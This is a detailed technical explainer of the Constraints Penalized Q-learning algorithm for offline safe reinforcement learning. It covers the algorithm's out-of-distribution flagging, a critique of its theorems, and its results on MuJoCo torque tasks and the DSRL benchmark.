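CPQ treats an action as unsafe if its estimated future cost exceeds the limit or if the data barely covers it. Unsafe actions contribute zero future reward to the backup. Xu and colleagues presented the algorithm at a workshop in 2021 and published the final version at the AI conference AAAI in 2022.

### A conflict between the cost limit and the data

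The obvious way to build a safe offline algorithm is to combine two existing techniques. A Lagrange multiplier keeps cost within the limit, and a second penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the critics' estimates are reliable. The policy must then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\le l\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\pi,b)\le\xi,$$

where $b(a\mid s)$ is an action's share of the data in that state, $D$ measures how far the policy departs from these shares, and $\xi$ is a small allowance.

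Xu and colleagues argue that a policy may be unable to meet both conditions when the data mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a future cost of 20, the other half have a cost of 60, and the limit is 30. A policy that copies the data has an expected cost of 40. To meet the limit, a policy must take the lower-cost actions at least 75% of the time. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the divergence of such a policy from the data is at least 0.13. No policy can therefore meet both conditions when $\xi=0.1$. A larger $\xi$ would allow such a policy but weaken the protection against unfamiliar actions everywhere else.

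Deleting the unsafe recordings removes the conflict but also throws away useful steps. Suppose an unsafe recording starts with a fast, harmless stretch and ends in a collision, while a safe recording is slow throughout. If both pass through the same state, a policy could combine the fast start with the safe ending. Researchers call this stitching, and it requires both recordings.

This tension between safety, reward and closeness to the data is still a problem, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

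### Flagging unfamiliar actions

CPQ has no penalty on the policy's overall distance from the data. It checks individual actions instead, using a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that it trains before the policy. The encoder turns a recorded action, given its state, into a short code $z$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. The two networks maximize

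$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(a\mid s,z)\big]-1.5\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big].$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes codes whose distribution $q$ differs from the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. For a code with a single number, the difference is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big).$$

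Common actions should get codes close to the standard normal distribution, and unusual actions should get codes farther from it. A code with $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.8$ has a KL divergence of 0.17 from the standard normal, while one with $\mu=3$ and $\sigma=0.5$ has a divergence of 4.8. CPQ flags an action as out-of-distribution if its code's divergence is at least a threshold $d$.

This check lets the policy change how often it takes familiar actions. In the earlier example, the policy could take the lower-cost actions all the time, because they are well represented in the data. BCQ and BEAR, the offline algorithms behind BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, also use an autoencoder, but BCQ uses it to generate actions and BEAR uses it to measure the policy's distance from the data.

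Xu and colleagues set $d$ to a percentile of the differences in the dataset and tried the 50th, 75th and 99th. The 75th worked best, because the 50th was too restrictive and the 99th allowed too many unfamiliar actions. But a quarter of the recorded actions have differences above the 75th percentile, so CPQ would flag about a quarter of the policy's actions even if the policy copied the data perfectly.

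CPQ also runs the encoder on actions that were not in the training data. The encoder may give such an action a code close to the standard normal distribution, and CPQ will then not flag it.

### Raising the estimated cost of flagged actions

For every state in a training batch, CPQ draws 10 actions from the current policy and picks out the flagged ones. Writing $\nu$ for the distribution of flagged actions, the cost critic minimizes

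$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\big)^2\Big]-w\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the ordinary backup target for cost. The first term fits the critic to the recorded costs. The second pushes up the estimates for flagged actions, with a strength $w$ that the paper writes as $\alpha$. If none of the 10 actions is flagged, only the first term remains.

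CPQ adjusts $w$ automatically, raising it while the average cost estimate for flagged actions is below $1.5\,l$ and lowering it when the average is above that. With a limit of 30, the target average is 45, well over the limit. Individual flagged actions can still have estimates within the limit. For example, two flagged actions with estimates of 75 and 15 average 45, but the 15 is below 30.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* raises the cost estimates for all actions that the policy favours. Xu and colleagues chose not to do this because it would also penalize a policy for choosing familiar actions.

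### Removing unsafe actions from the reward backup

The reward critic moves towards the target

$$y_r=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s',a')\le l\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. This one test covers both kinds of unsafe action, because the cost critic already gives flagged actions an estimated cost above the limit. Zero is a pessimistic value only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.

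Suppose a recorded step has a reward of 1, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $l=30$. In the next state, the policy is equally likely to take either of two actions. One has $Q_r=10$ and $Q_c=40$, and the other has $Q_r=6$ and $Q_c=20$. The ordinary target is

$$1+0.99\times(0.5\times10+0.5\times6)=8.92.$$

CPQ replaces the 10 with zero, because a cost of 40 exceeds the limit:

$$1+0.99\times(0.5\times0+0.5\times6)=3.97.$$

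Kalweit and colleagues' Constrained Q-learning would take the maximum over safe actions and get $1+0.99\times6=6.94$, the value of always choosing the safe action next. CPQ's target is lower because the unsafe action keeps its 50% probability and contributes nothing. CPQ's target therefore depends on how often the current policy would act unsafely and on the safe action's value.

This example also shows that CPQ's test is stricter than a limit on expected cost. The two next actions have an average cost of exactly 30, so choosing each half the time satisfies a limit on expected cost from that state. A Lagrangian method could keep this mixture and its higher reward, but CPQ rules it out because it tests each action separately.

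The backup tests the *next* action, not the one whose value it updates. An unsafe action can therefore keep a high $Q_r$ of its own, and a policy that maximized $Q_r$ alone would choose it. CPQ prevents this by applying the same indicator when it updates the policy, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s,a)\le l\big)\,Q_r(s,a)\Big].$$

In the example, the two next actions now score 0 and 6, so the policy should shift towards the second, safe one. Once it takes the unsafe action only 10% of the time, the backup target rises to $1+0.99\times0.9\times6=6.35$. If it never takes the unsafe action, the target reaches 6.94. The extra pessimism is therefore temporary if the policy does shift.

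Each training step updates the cost critic, then two reward critics, then the policy. Xu and colleagues set the policy's learning rate to a hundredth of the critics', which gives the critics time to adapt as the policy changes.

### Why CPQ has no multiplier on cost

In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues tried training CPQ's policy to maximize $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, as SAC-Lagrangian does. They found that this did not work well, though they give no figures. They attribute the failure to the cost critic, which is deliberately trained to overestimate the cost of flagged actions. Because a neural network gives similar actions similar values, the overestimation spreads to familiar actions near the edge of the data.

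Suppose a familiar action has a true cost of 20, but a flagged neighbour raises its estimate to 28. With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty on this action rises from 10 to 14, and the policy may stop choosing it. Inflated estimates could also keep raising the multiplier, even if the policy's true cost were acceptable. Under CPQ, the action passes the test with either estimate, since both are below 30.

With a threshold, small errors matter more near the limit. If the estimate rose to 31, CPQ would remove the action's entire future reward, whereas a multiplier would only increase the penalty slightly. Replacing the multiplier with a threshold test therefore makes CPQ less sensitive to most errors in estimated cost but more sensitive to errors that push the estimate across the limit.

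The published pseudocode lists a "Lagrange multiplier", but this is the weight $w$ on flagged actions. It enforces the target of $1.5\,l$ for those actions and does not weigh cost against reward.

### Theorem 1: flagged actions exceed the limit

The theory calls an action out-of-distribution if its share of the data is at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its share among flagged actions, so $b(a\mid s)/\nu(a\mid s)\le\varepsilon$. Theorem 1 assumes exact values stored in a table, with no neural network. It gives the cost critic's final estimate $\hat Q_c$ as

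$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=Q_c(s,a)+\frac{w}{2}\Big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{b}\Big](s,a).$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $P^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy. The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$, so the increase is $w/2$ times the sum of the ratio $\nu/b$ for the current action and the discounted ratios expected at later steps. By the theorem, a large enough $w$ raises the cost value of every out-of-distribution action to the limit or above.

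For example, suppose an action makes up 2% of the data in some state and 20% of the flagged actions, which gives a ratio of 10. If its true cost is 20 and no flagged actions follow, $w=2$ raises the estimate by $\tfrac22\times10=10$, from 20 to the limit of 30.

The paper's proof contains an error in how large $w$ must be. Its condition is

$$w\ge 2\varepsilon\,\max_{s,a}\,\big(l-Q_c(s,a)\big)(I-\gamma P^\pi)(s,a),$$

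and the proof relies on $I-\gamma P^\pi$ having no negative entries. That is true of its inverse but not of the matrix itself. Read as a matrix multiplying a vector, the condition can give a weight that is far too small. Take a flagged action with zero cost, followed only by familiar actions that also have zero cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $l=30$, the condition asks for $w=0.6\varepsilon$. If the action's ratio is $1/\varepsilon$, its estimate rises only to 0.3.

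A large enough weight $w$ fixes this. Later steps can only add to the estimate, so the current action's ratio alone is enough if $w/(2\varepsilon)\ge l-Q_c$. Since costs are never negative, $w\ge2\varepsilon l$ always works. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $l=30$, a weight of 6 is sufficient.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes every flagged action occurs in the data with positive probability, because the formula divides by $b(a\mid s)$. The theorem therefore leaves out actions that never occur in the data, for which offline learning is most dangerous. With continuous motor torques, almost every action the policy proposes will differ at least slightly from every recorded one.

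CPQ shares this limitation with Conservative Q-learning, which uses nearly the same formula to lower reward estimates instead of raising cost estimates. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) openly state the assumption that every action has a positive probability in the recorded behaviour. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer objected that continuous problems always include actions outside the dataset, for which the formula divides by zero.

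CPQ's objective has no squared-error term to hold down the cost estimate for an action that never occurs in the data. In a table, that estimate would keep rising as long as $w$ stayed positive. A higher cost estimate favors safety, so the method may well work where the theorem does not apply. In practice, how far the estimate rises depends on the automatic adjustment of $w$ and on how the network generalizes, and the theorem covers neither.

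The formula also contradicts the paper's informal claim that a suitable $w$ leaves the estimates for familiar actions unchanged. Part of the increase carries over to a familiar action's estimate if the policy is likely to take a flagged action afterwards.

### Theorem 2: a bound on estimates

Theorem 2 describes the result of repeating the backups indefinitely. For every state in the dataset, it claims that

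$$\hat V_c(s)\le l\qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|V_r^*(s)-\hat V_r(s)\big|\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,G(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\delta}.$$

$\hat V_c$ and $\hat V_r$ are the critics' estimates, averaged over the policy's actions. $V_r^*$ is the reward value of the best safe policy the dataset can support, and $\delta$ is an upper bound on the squared error of each backup. $G(\varepsilon)$ is $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$ plus a term that grows when some of the states the policy visits are rare in the dataset.

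The cost claim bounds only the *estimated* cost. If the critic estimates a cost of 25 for a policy whose true cost is 40, the policy satisfies the theorem but exceeds the limit. This cannot happen under the exact conditions of Theorem 1, because the estimate is never below the true cost, but that isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained on a finite dataset.

Xu and colleagues derive the claim from the policy objective, to which actions with an estimated cost over the limit add nothing. The derivation works only if each state has at least one action with an estimated cost within the limit and a positive reward value. If every action in a state is over the limit, the objective there is zero for any policy, and the policy's estimated cost stays above the limit. The claim also covers only states in the dataset, but a new policy may reach other states when it runs.

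The reward bound is too loose to be informative at the paper's own settings. With $\gamma=0.995$ and perfect coverage, so that only the first part of $G$ remains, the factor in front of $\sqrt\delta$ is about 2.3 million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no policy's value can exceed 200. The bound therefore rules out nothing unless the squared error $\delta$ is below about $8\times10^{-9}$.

Coverage loosens the bound further. The denominator of the second part of $G$ contains the data's lowest visiting probability among the states the policy visits. If the policy visits a million distinct states, this probability cannot exceed one in a million. The appendix to the workshop version also assumes that the data adequately represents future states under *any* sequence of policies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant constant could be infinite if a single deterministic policy collected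 the dataset.

That appendix is also inconsistent about $\varepsilon$. The proof derives a coverage term proportional to $1-\varepsilon$, but the theorem it is meant to prove has $\varepsilon$ instead, and the final bound uses the theorem's version. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, restoring the derived factor makes the second part of $G$ about ten times larger. Xu and colleagues say that adjusting the flagging threshold $d$ can make $G$ as small as possible, but the derivation does not support their description of the dependence on $\varepsilon$, so the evidence for CPQ is mainly experimental.

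### The torque experiment

The original experiment used three robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d. At every step, the agent chose each motor's torque. The reward came from the standard movement tasks, and the cost was the amount of torque, on the reasoning that high torque wears out motors. The limit on discounted cost was 30, which allows a steady cost of about 0.15 per step with a discount factor of 0.995.

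For each robot, Xu and colleagues used CPO to train a safe policy at the same limit of 30, and PPO to train an unsafe policy that earned more reward. Each policy supplied half of a dataset of 2 million samples. All the offline algorithms learned from these datasets for 500,000 steps, with 10 test episodes after every 5,000 steps.

The four baselines were:

- BCQ-Lag, which makes small changes to actions generated from the data and adjusts a multiplier on cost.
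- BEAR-Lag, which uses one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data.
- Constrained Batch Policy Learning (CBPL), a 2019 offline method for discrete actions that Xu and colleagues adapted to continuous ones.
- BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe half of the data.

CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while keeping to the limit, though the paper shows these results only as learning curves. BEAR-Lag's two multipliers rose in turn, each when the policy was breaking its condition, and together they outweighed the reward. This fits the conflict that motivated CPQ. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves zigzagged for similar reasons. CBPL diverged on all three robots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to large errors in the values of out-of-distribution actions.

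Comparing an algorithm with BC-Safe tests whether it does more than copy the safe recordings. CPQ outperformed BC-Safe, so the unsafe half of the data evidently helped. The experiment does not show whether CPQ combined parts of different recordings or took more rewarding actions within the limit.

The setting favoured a cost critic because torque produces a cost at every step and follows directly from the chosen action. The data came from only two policies per robot, one of them trained with CPO at exactly the limit used in the test. Xu and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance. CPQ performs much worse on later benchmarks, which cover many more tasks.

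Tuning was roughly comparable. Xu and colleagues searched three values of $d$ for CPQ, and four values each for BCQ-Lag's range of changes and BEAR-Lag's permitted distance from the data. They do not explain how they chose among these values. If they used test episodes in the simulator, someone with only recorded data could not do the same.

Xu and colleagues also varied the limit and found that CPQ adapted well. They suggest that a designer could therefore choose a new limit after collecting the data. CPQ would need retraining, since both the reward backup and the policy objective use the limit, but it would not need new data. BC-Safe cannot adapt this way because it only imitates a policy trained for the original limit.

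CPQ's cost sometimes settled below the limit, so it may have earned less reward than the limit allowed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which sometimes flagged normal actions as unfamiliar and so made their estimated costs too high. This is unsurprising with $d$ at the 75th percentile. They expect better detection of unfamiliar actions to improve the results. But better detection might not bring the cost all the way up to the limit, because CPQ's test of each action is also stricter than a limit on average cost. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two causes.

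## Scores of constrained Q-learning on the standard offline datasets

Most papers on offline safe reinforcement learning now test on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark by Liu and colleagues. CPQ does much worse on DSRL than in the original torque experiment. On some tasks its cost is many times the limit, and on others it stays within the limit but gets almost no reward.

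### What the datasets contain

DSRL has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recorded episodes from three simulators:

- Safety-Gymnasium provides 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a point robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a simulated robot runs under a speed limit.
- BulletSafetyGym provides eight running and circling tasks with shorter episodes.
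- MetaDrive provides nine driving tasks, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding all have a cost.

For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe algorithms, including CPO, CVPO and Lagrangian methods, and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training to produce episodes with many combinations of reward and cost. They then removed episodes that were close to many others in total reward and cost. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressive a standard driver model was. The datasets are therefore much more varied than those in the torque experiment.

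In the Goal, Button and Push tasks, the simulator places objects at random, so a recorded episode can have a high reward and no cost just because nothing stood between the robot and its goal. An algorithm that imitates such an episode may not do as well on a harder layout.

### How the benchmark scores a policy

The benchmark rescales each policy's total reward $R$ and divides its total cost $C$ by the limit:

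$$\text{normalized reward}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad \text{normalized cost}=\frac{C}{l}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total episode rewards recorded for the task, so a negative reward score means the policy earned less reward than in any recorded episode. A cost above 1 violates the constraint.

Each algorithm is trained at three limits, with three random seeds per limit. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Each trained policy runs for 20 test episodes, so every score is an average over 180 episodes.

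Averaging over limits can hide a violation. Suppose a policy has a cost of 15 per episode whether the limit is 10, 20 or 40. Its normalized costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. Because this average is below 1, the benchmark counts the policy as safe, although its cost exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

Liu and colleagues tuned the algorithms by running them in the simulators, to measure the best each could achieve. They also tuned the safety settings at a limit of 40, the loosest of the three limits in two of the simulators.

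### The rival baselines

The benchmark compares CPQ with six other algorithms:

- BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are the Lagrangian baselines from the torque experiment, here with a PID multiplier.
- COptiDICE estimates how to reweight the recorded states and actions so that they match the behaviour of a good policy within the limit.
- BC-All imitates the whole dataset.
- BC-Safe imitates only the episodes that stayed within the limit.
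- The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts the next action from recent states and actions, together with the reward and cost that the agent should still collect before the episode ends.

Unlike CPQ, CDT can follow a new limit without retraining, because the permitted cost is one of its inputs.

The table shows average reward and cost for each simulator in the version published in 2024. The last two columns show how many tasks each algorithm completed with an average cost within the limit, and how many of those also had a reward above 0.04.

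| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Within limit (of 38) | Within limit, reward above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 | 29 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 | 6 |
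| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 | 8 |

CPQ ranks third by number of safe tasks, almost level with CDT. But its reward is at most 0.04 on 14 of its 20 safe tasks, and at least 0.20 on the other six. CPQ earned the highest reward of any algorithm within the limit on only one task, BallCircle, in which a ball rolls in circles.

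### Two opposite failures

CPQ's worst violations were on the Button tasks. On CarButton1, it had a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 9.66. BC-All, which copies the data without using the cost limit, had a cost of 1.38 on the same task. On the harder CarButton2, CPQ's cost was 12.51.

These costs are higher than any in the data. Liu and colleagues give 250 as the highest cost of any recorded CarButton1 episode. A policy that reached 250 in every test would have normalized costs of 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 at the three limits, which average 7.3. CPQ averaged 9.66, so its average cost per episode must have exceeded 250 at one or more of the limits. For CarButton2, the same calculation gives an average of at most 8.75 for a policy that stays within the recorded range.

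The limit may also have had little effect on what CPQ learned there. If a policy has the same cost at all three limits, dividing that cost by 20, 40 and 80 gives scores whose standard deviation is about 53% of their mean. For CPQ, the figure was 59% on CarButton1 and close to 53% on several other tasks. This is weak evidence, because BC-All ignores the limit, yet its standard deviations are too small to fit the pattern.

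No algorithm achieved a reward above 0.07 on any Button task while staying within the limit, so CPQ's high rewards on those tasks are not evidence that a better safe policy was available.

On MetaDrive, CPQ failed in the opposite way. Its cost was at most 0.08 on all nine tasks, but every reward was negative. CDT did better with the same data, averaging a reward of 0.42 at a cost of 0.80. On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, CPQ and BEAR-Lag both had zero cost and a reward of −1.01. Their returns were below the worst recorded return by slightly more than the gap between the worst and best recorded returns.

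On a few tasks, CPQ both earned a low reward and exceeded the cost limit. On DroneCircle, for example, its reward was −0.22 and its cost was 1.28.

Liu and colleagues attribute these inconsistent results mainly to errors in estimated cost. Task length may also matter. On BulletSafetyGym's circling task with the car, CPQ had a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.33. On two nearly identical tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, which have longer episodes and shorter time steps, its costs were 2.29 and 2.69.

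### What the averages conceal

The first version of the paper, from 2023, has a main table with 23 of the 38 tasks. CPQ was within the limit on 11 of them, and on seven of those its reward was at most 0.04. The averages in that table suggest something milder. For the five BulletSafetyGym tasks, CPQ's average reward was 0.17 and its average cost 1.03, which looks like a weak policy that just misses the limit. The individual scores are quite different:

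| Task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CarCircle | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| DroneCircle | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| DroneRun | 0.33 | 3.52 |

CPQ did well on one task, earned nothing on two and broke the limit on two. No single policy performed like the average.

A few extreme scores strongly affect CPQ's averages over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The two CarButton tasks account for 38% of its total cost, and without them its average cost would fall from 2.79 to 1.92. Without AntVelocity, its average reward would rise from 0.27 to 0.34.

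The 2024 version kept CPQ's scores on the Safety-Gymnasium and BulletSafetyGym tasks the same, but moved the complete results into the main table and added standard deviations. The averages in the main table changed because it now covers more tasks. The average BulletSafetyGym reward, for example, rose from 0.17 to 0.33. Anyone quoting these averages needs to state which tasks they cover.

Some of the results classed as safe are also less certain than they look. On PointCircle1, CPQ's average cost was 0.75, below the limit of 1, but the standard deviation was 1.86, so some episodes or runs must have gone well over the limit.

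### Less data and misleading data

Liu and colleagues also tested each algorithm on altered versions of the datasets. They show these results only as plots, averaged over the tasks in each simulator.

The first test used smaller shares of the recorded episodes for training. Most algorithms had higher costs with less data. Costs rose noticeably for CPQ and BCQ-Lag but hardly changed for CDT. This is a drawback for CPQ in practice, since someone who needs an offline algorithm often has little data and no safe way to collect more.

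The second test removed the most rewarding episodes from either the low-cost or the high-cost half of the data. Without the most rewarding low-cost episodes, the remaining data made risky behavior look more rewarding, and the algorithms usually learned policies with high reward and high cost on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. Removing the most rewarding high-cost episodes tended to lower costs. The same algorithm can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the dataset's mix of good and bad episodes.

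In the last test, Liu and colleagues added outliers by relabelling 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost episodes as having a high reward and a cost within the limit. Real data might contain such episodes if a reckless driver happened to avoid an accident. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose.

### CPQ's scores in a later paper

Researchers who use DSRL can rerun the baselines or copy the published scores. Hu and colleagues seem to have done some of each in their 2026 paper, which introduces the Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT). They write that they ran the baselines themselves with Liu and colleagues' code, at a limit of 10 for every task. The table compares their CPQ scores with the original ones on selected tasks.

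| Task | Liu and colleagues, three limits | Hu and colleagues, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.69 / 3.20 | 0.69 / 3.20 |
| PointButton2 | 0.58 / 4.30 | 0.58 / 4.30 |
| CarButton1 | 0.42 / 9.66 | 0.42 / 9.66 |
| CarButton2 | 0.37 / 12.51 | 0.37 / 12.51 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.79 / 1.42 | 0.33 / 4.93 |
| CarPush2 | 0.24 / 4.25 | −0.03 / 10.00 |
| CarCircle2 | 0.44 / 2.69 | 0.50 / 0.13 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.14 / 2.11 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
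| DroneRun | 0.33 / 3.52 | 0.46 / 0.00 |

The scores on all four Button tasks are identical, as are those of BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE on the same tasks, for a total of 24 matching numbers. New runs at a different limit would almost certainly not reproduce averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80 to two decimal places, so Hu and colleagues probably copied these scores, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

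A normalized cost copied from the original experiment corresponds to a different cost per episode if the limit is 10. At that limit, 9.66 is about 97 per episode, but in the original experiment it means that CPQ's cost was above 250 at one or more limits. The Button rows therefore don't show how CPQ performs at a limit of 10.

Most of the other CPQ scores differ from the original ones, so they came from new runs or another source. The accompanying text does not always match these scores. Hu and colleagues cite CarGoal1 and CarGoal2 as examples of CPQ earning high rewards by exceeding the limit, but their table lists rewards of only 0.33 and 0.10 for these tasks. The original rewards of 0.79 and 0.65 fit the description better.

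Overall, CPQ looks better in this table than in the original, despite the stricter limit. It is within the limit on 27 tasks, compared with 20 in the original, and has a reward above 0.04 on 15 of them, compared with six. How the results were selected may explain part of this. Hu and colleagues report the configuration with the highest reward within the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none was within it. Liu and colleagues report the final policy from each training run. Choosing configurations by their test results favours every algorithm, especially where results vary a lot between configurations.

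In both tables, CPQ has a negative reward and almost no cost on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its rating changes from unsafe to safe on HopperVelocity and DroneRun. This is only one paper, and others may have rerun every baseline. The CarButton1 score is a quick way to check, because a CPQ reward of 0.42 with a cost of 9.66 almost certainly comes from Liu and colleagues' table.

### CPQ against plain imitation

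CPQ outperformed BC-Safe in the torque experiment, and DSRL allows the same comparison on far more tasks. Achiam's rule, which puts the limit before reward, gives these results for the scores of Liu and colleagues:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both within the limit, BC-Safe earns more | 13 |
| Only BC-Safe within the limit | 13 |
| Both within the limit, CPQ earns more | 5 |
| Only CPQ within the limit | 2 |
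| Both over the limit | 5 |

BC-Safe did better on 26 of the 38 tasks, and CPQ did better on seven. CPQ's rewards were 0.03 and −0.05 on the two tasks where only CPQ was safe.

The result also reverses on the three robots from the original experiment when the constraint is a speed limit instead of a cost on torque. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, both methods stayed within the limit, but CPQ earned rewards of 0.29 and 0.04, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 for BC-Safe. On Hopper, CPQ earned 0.14 and exceeded the limit, while BC-Safe earned 0.36 and stayed within it.

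This doesn't contradict the torque results, because the cost, the data and the limits are different, and DSRL has no torque task. The code is a new implementation by Liu and colleagues, who warn that many papers report weak results for older algorithms because of poor implementations. DSRL may also favour imitation, since much of its data comes from algorithms trained to be safe, which gives BC-Safe good examples to copy. A dataset with few safe episodes would be a harder test for BC-Safe.

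CPQ's five clear wins show that it can sometimes learn a better policy from mixed data than imitation can. On CarCircle its reward was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for BC-Safe, at less than half the cost. But it does not do this reliably, and the dataset alone is not enough to predict whether CPQ will produce a policy like the one for CarCircle or the one for CarButton1.

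## Why Constraints Penalized Q-learning becomes too cautious or stops improving, and proposed repairs

CPQ can be both too cautious and unsafe for related reasons. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes both failures in offline safe learning to out-of-distribution states and actions. At least five problems could contribute to them in CPQ. Xu and colleagues attributed the low costs in their own experiments to the first, false flags. The other four follow from the formulas or from simple statistics, and neither Xu and colleagues nor the papers proposing repairs tested them separately.

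### Familiar actions flagged by mistake

In the earlier worked backup, a recorded step had a reward of 1, the limit was 30, and the policy could continue with an unsafe action ($Q_c=40$) or a safe one ($Q_r=6$, $Q_c=20$). The target started at 3.97 and rose to 6.94 as the policy learned to choose the safe action. Now suppose CPQ mistakes the safe action for an unfamiliar one and raises its estimated cost from 20 to 31. Neither action passes the test, and the target becomes

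$$1+0.99\times(0.5\times0+0.5\times0)=1.$$

The recorded step loses all its future value, even though a safe continuation exists. Shifting the policy towards the safe action no longer helps, because that action now contributes zero too.

Such mistakes should be common at the published settings. CPQ draws 10 actions from the policy in each state, and its threshold flags about a quarter of the recorded actions. If the policy matched the data exactly and the same share of actions were flagged in every state, the chance that at least one of the 10 is flagged would be $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%.

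Backups then spread the error to earlier steps. Suppose a false flag raises an action's cost estimate from 20 to 45, which is CPQ's average target at this limit, and the policy takes that action half the time. The estimate for the preceding action rises by $0.99\times0.5\times25\approx12.4$. If the preceding action also has a true cost of 20, its estimate becomes 32.4 and it fails the test, although CPQ never flagged it. In a chain of such actions, where each leads with certainty to the next, the excess would stay above 10 for another 21 earlier steps.

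*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) introduced FISOR, which doesn't need to detect unfamiliar actions when it learns reward values. It uses Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method whose backups contain only recorded actions. Instead of asking what the current policy would do next, IQL fits a state value $V_r$ to the values of recorded actions by minimizing

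$$\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s).$$

FISOR sets $\tau=0.9$, so an error counts nine times as much when $V_r$ is below an action's value as when it is above. If a state has two recorded actions, equally common and worth 0 and 10, $V_r$ settles at 9. The estimate moves towards the value of the best recorded action without using the values of unrecorded ones. FISOR also learns its safety estimates separately, so a mistake in them cannot erase a reward value.

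### A limit at every state instead of on average

Suppose a delivery robot meets a crowd on 10% of its trips, and the lowest-cost route through the crowd has a cost of 5. The other trips have zero cost. If the robot always takes the lowest-cost route, its expected cost is $0.1\times5=0.5$, which is within a limit of 1. But in the crowd, every action has an estimated cost of at least 5, so CPQ rejects them all.

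This lowers earlier reward values modestly. If every trip is worth 10, ignoring discounting, the value before the robot meets the crowd falls from 10 to 9. The effect on behaviour in the crowd could be worse. CPQ's policy objective is zero there for every action, so a route with a cost of 50 scores the same as one with a cost of 5. If the robot happens to take the higher-cost route, its expected cost is 5, five times the limit, so a test that is too strict can lead to violations.

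Converting the episode limit to a discounted one can also make the per-state test too strict. DSRL limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, while $Q_c$ is a discounted sum. With 1,000 steps, $\gamma=0.99$ and an episode limit of 20, the conversion that Li and colleagues use for SAC-Lagrangian gives a limit of about 2. A robot that crosses one hazard for 20 consecutive steps, at a cost of 1 per step, would exactly meet the episode limit. But its $Q_c$ at the edge of the hazard is 18.2, about nine times the converted limit. A crossing longer than two steps would fail the per-state test.

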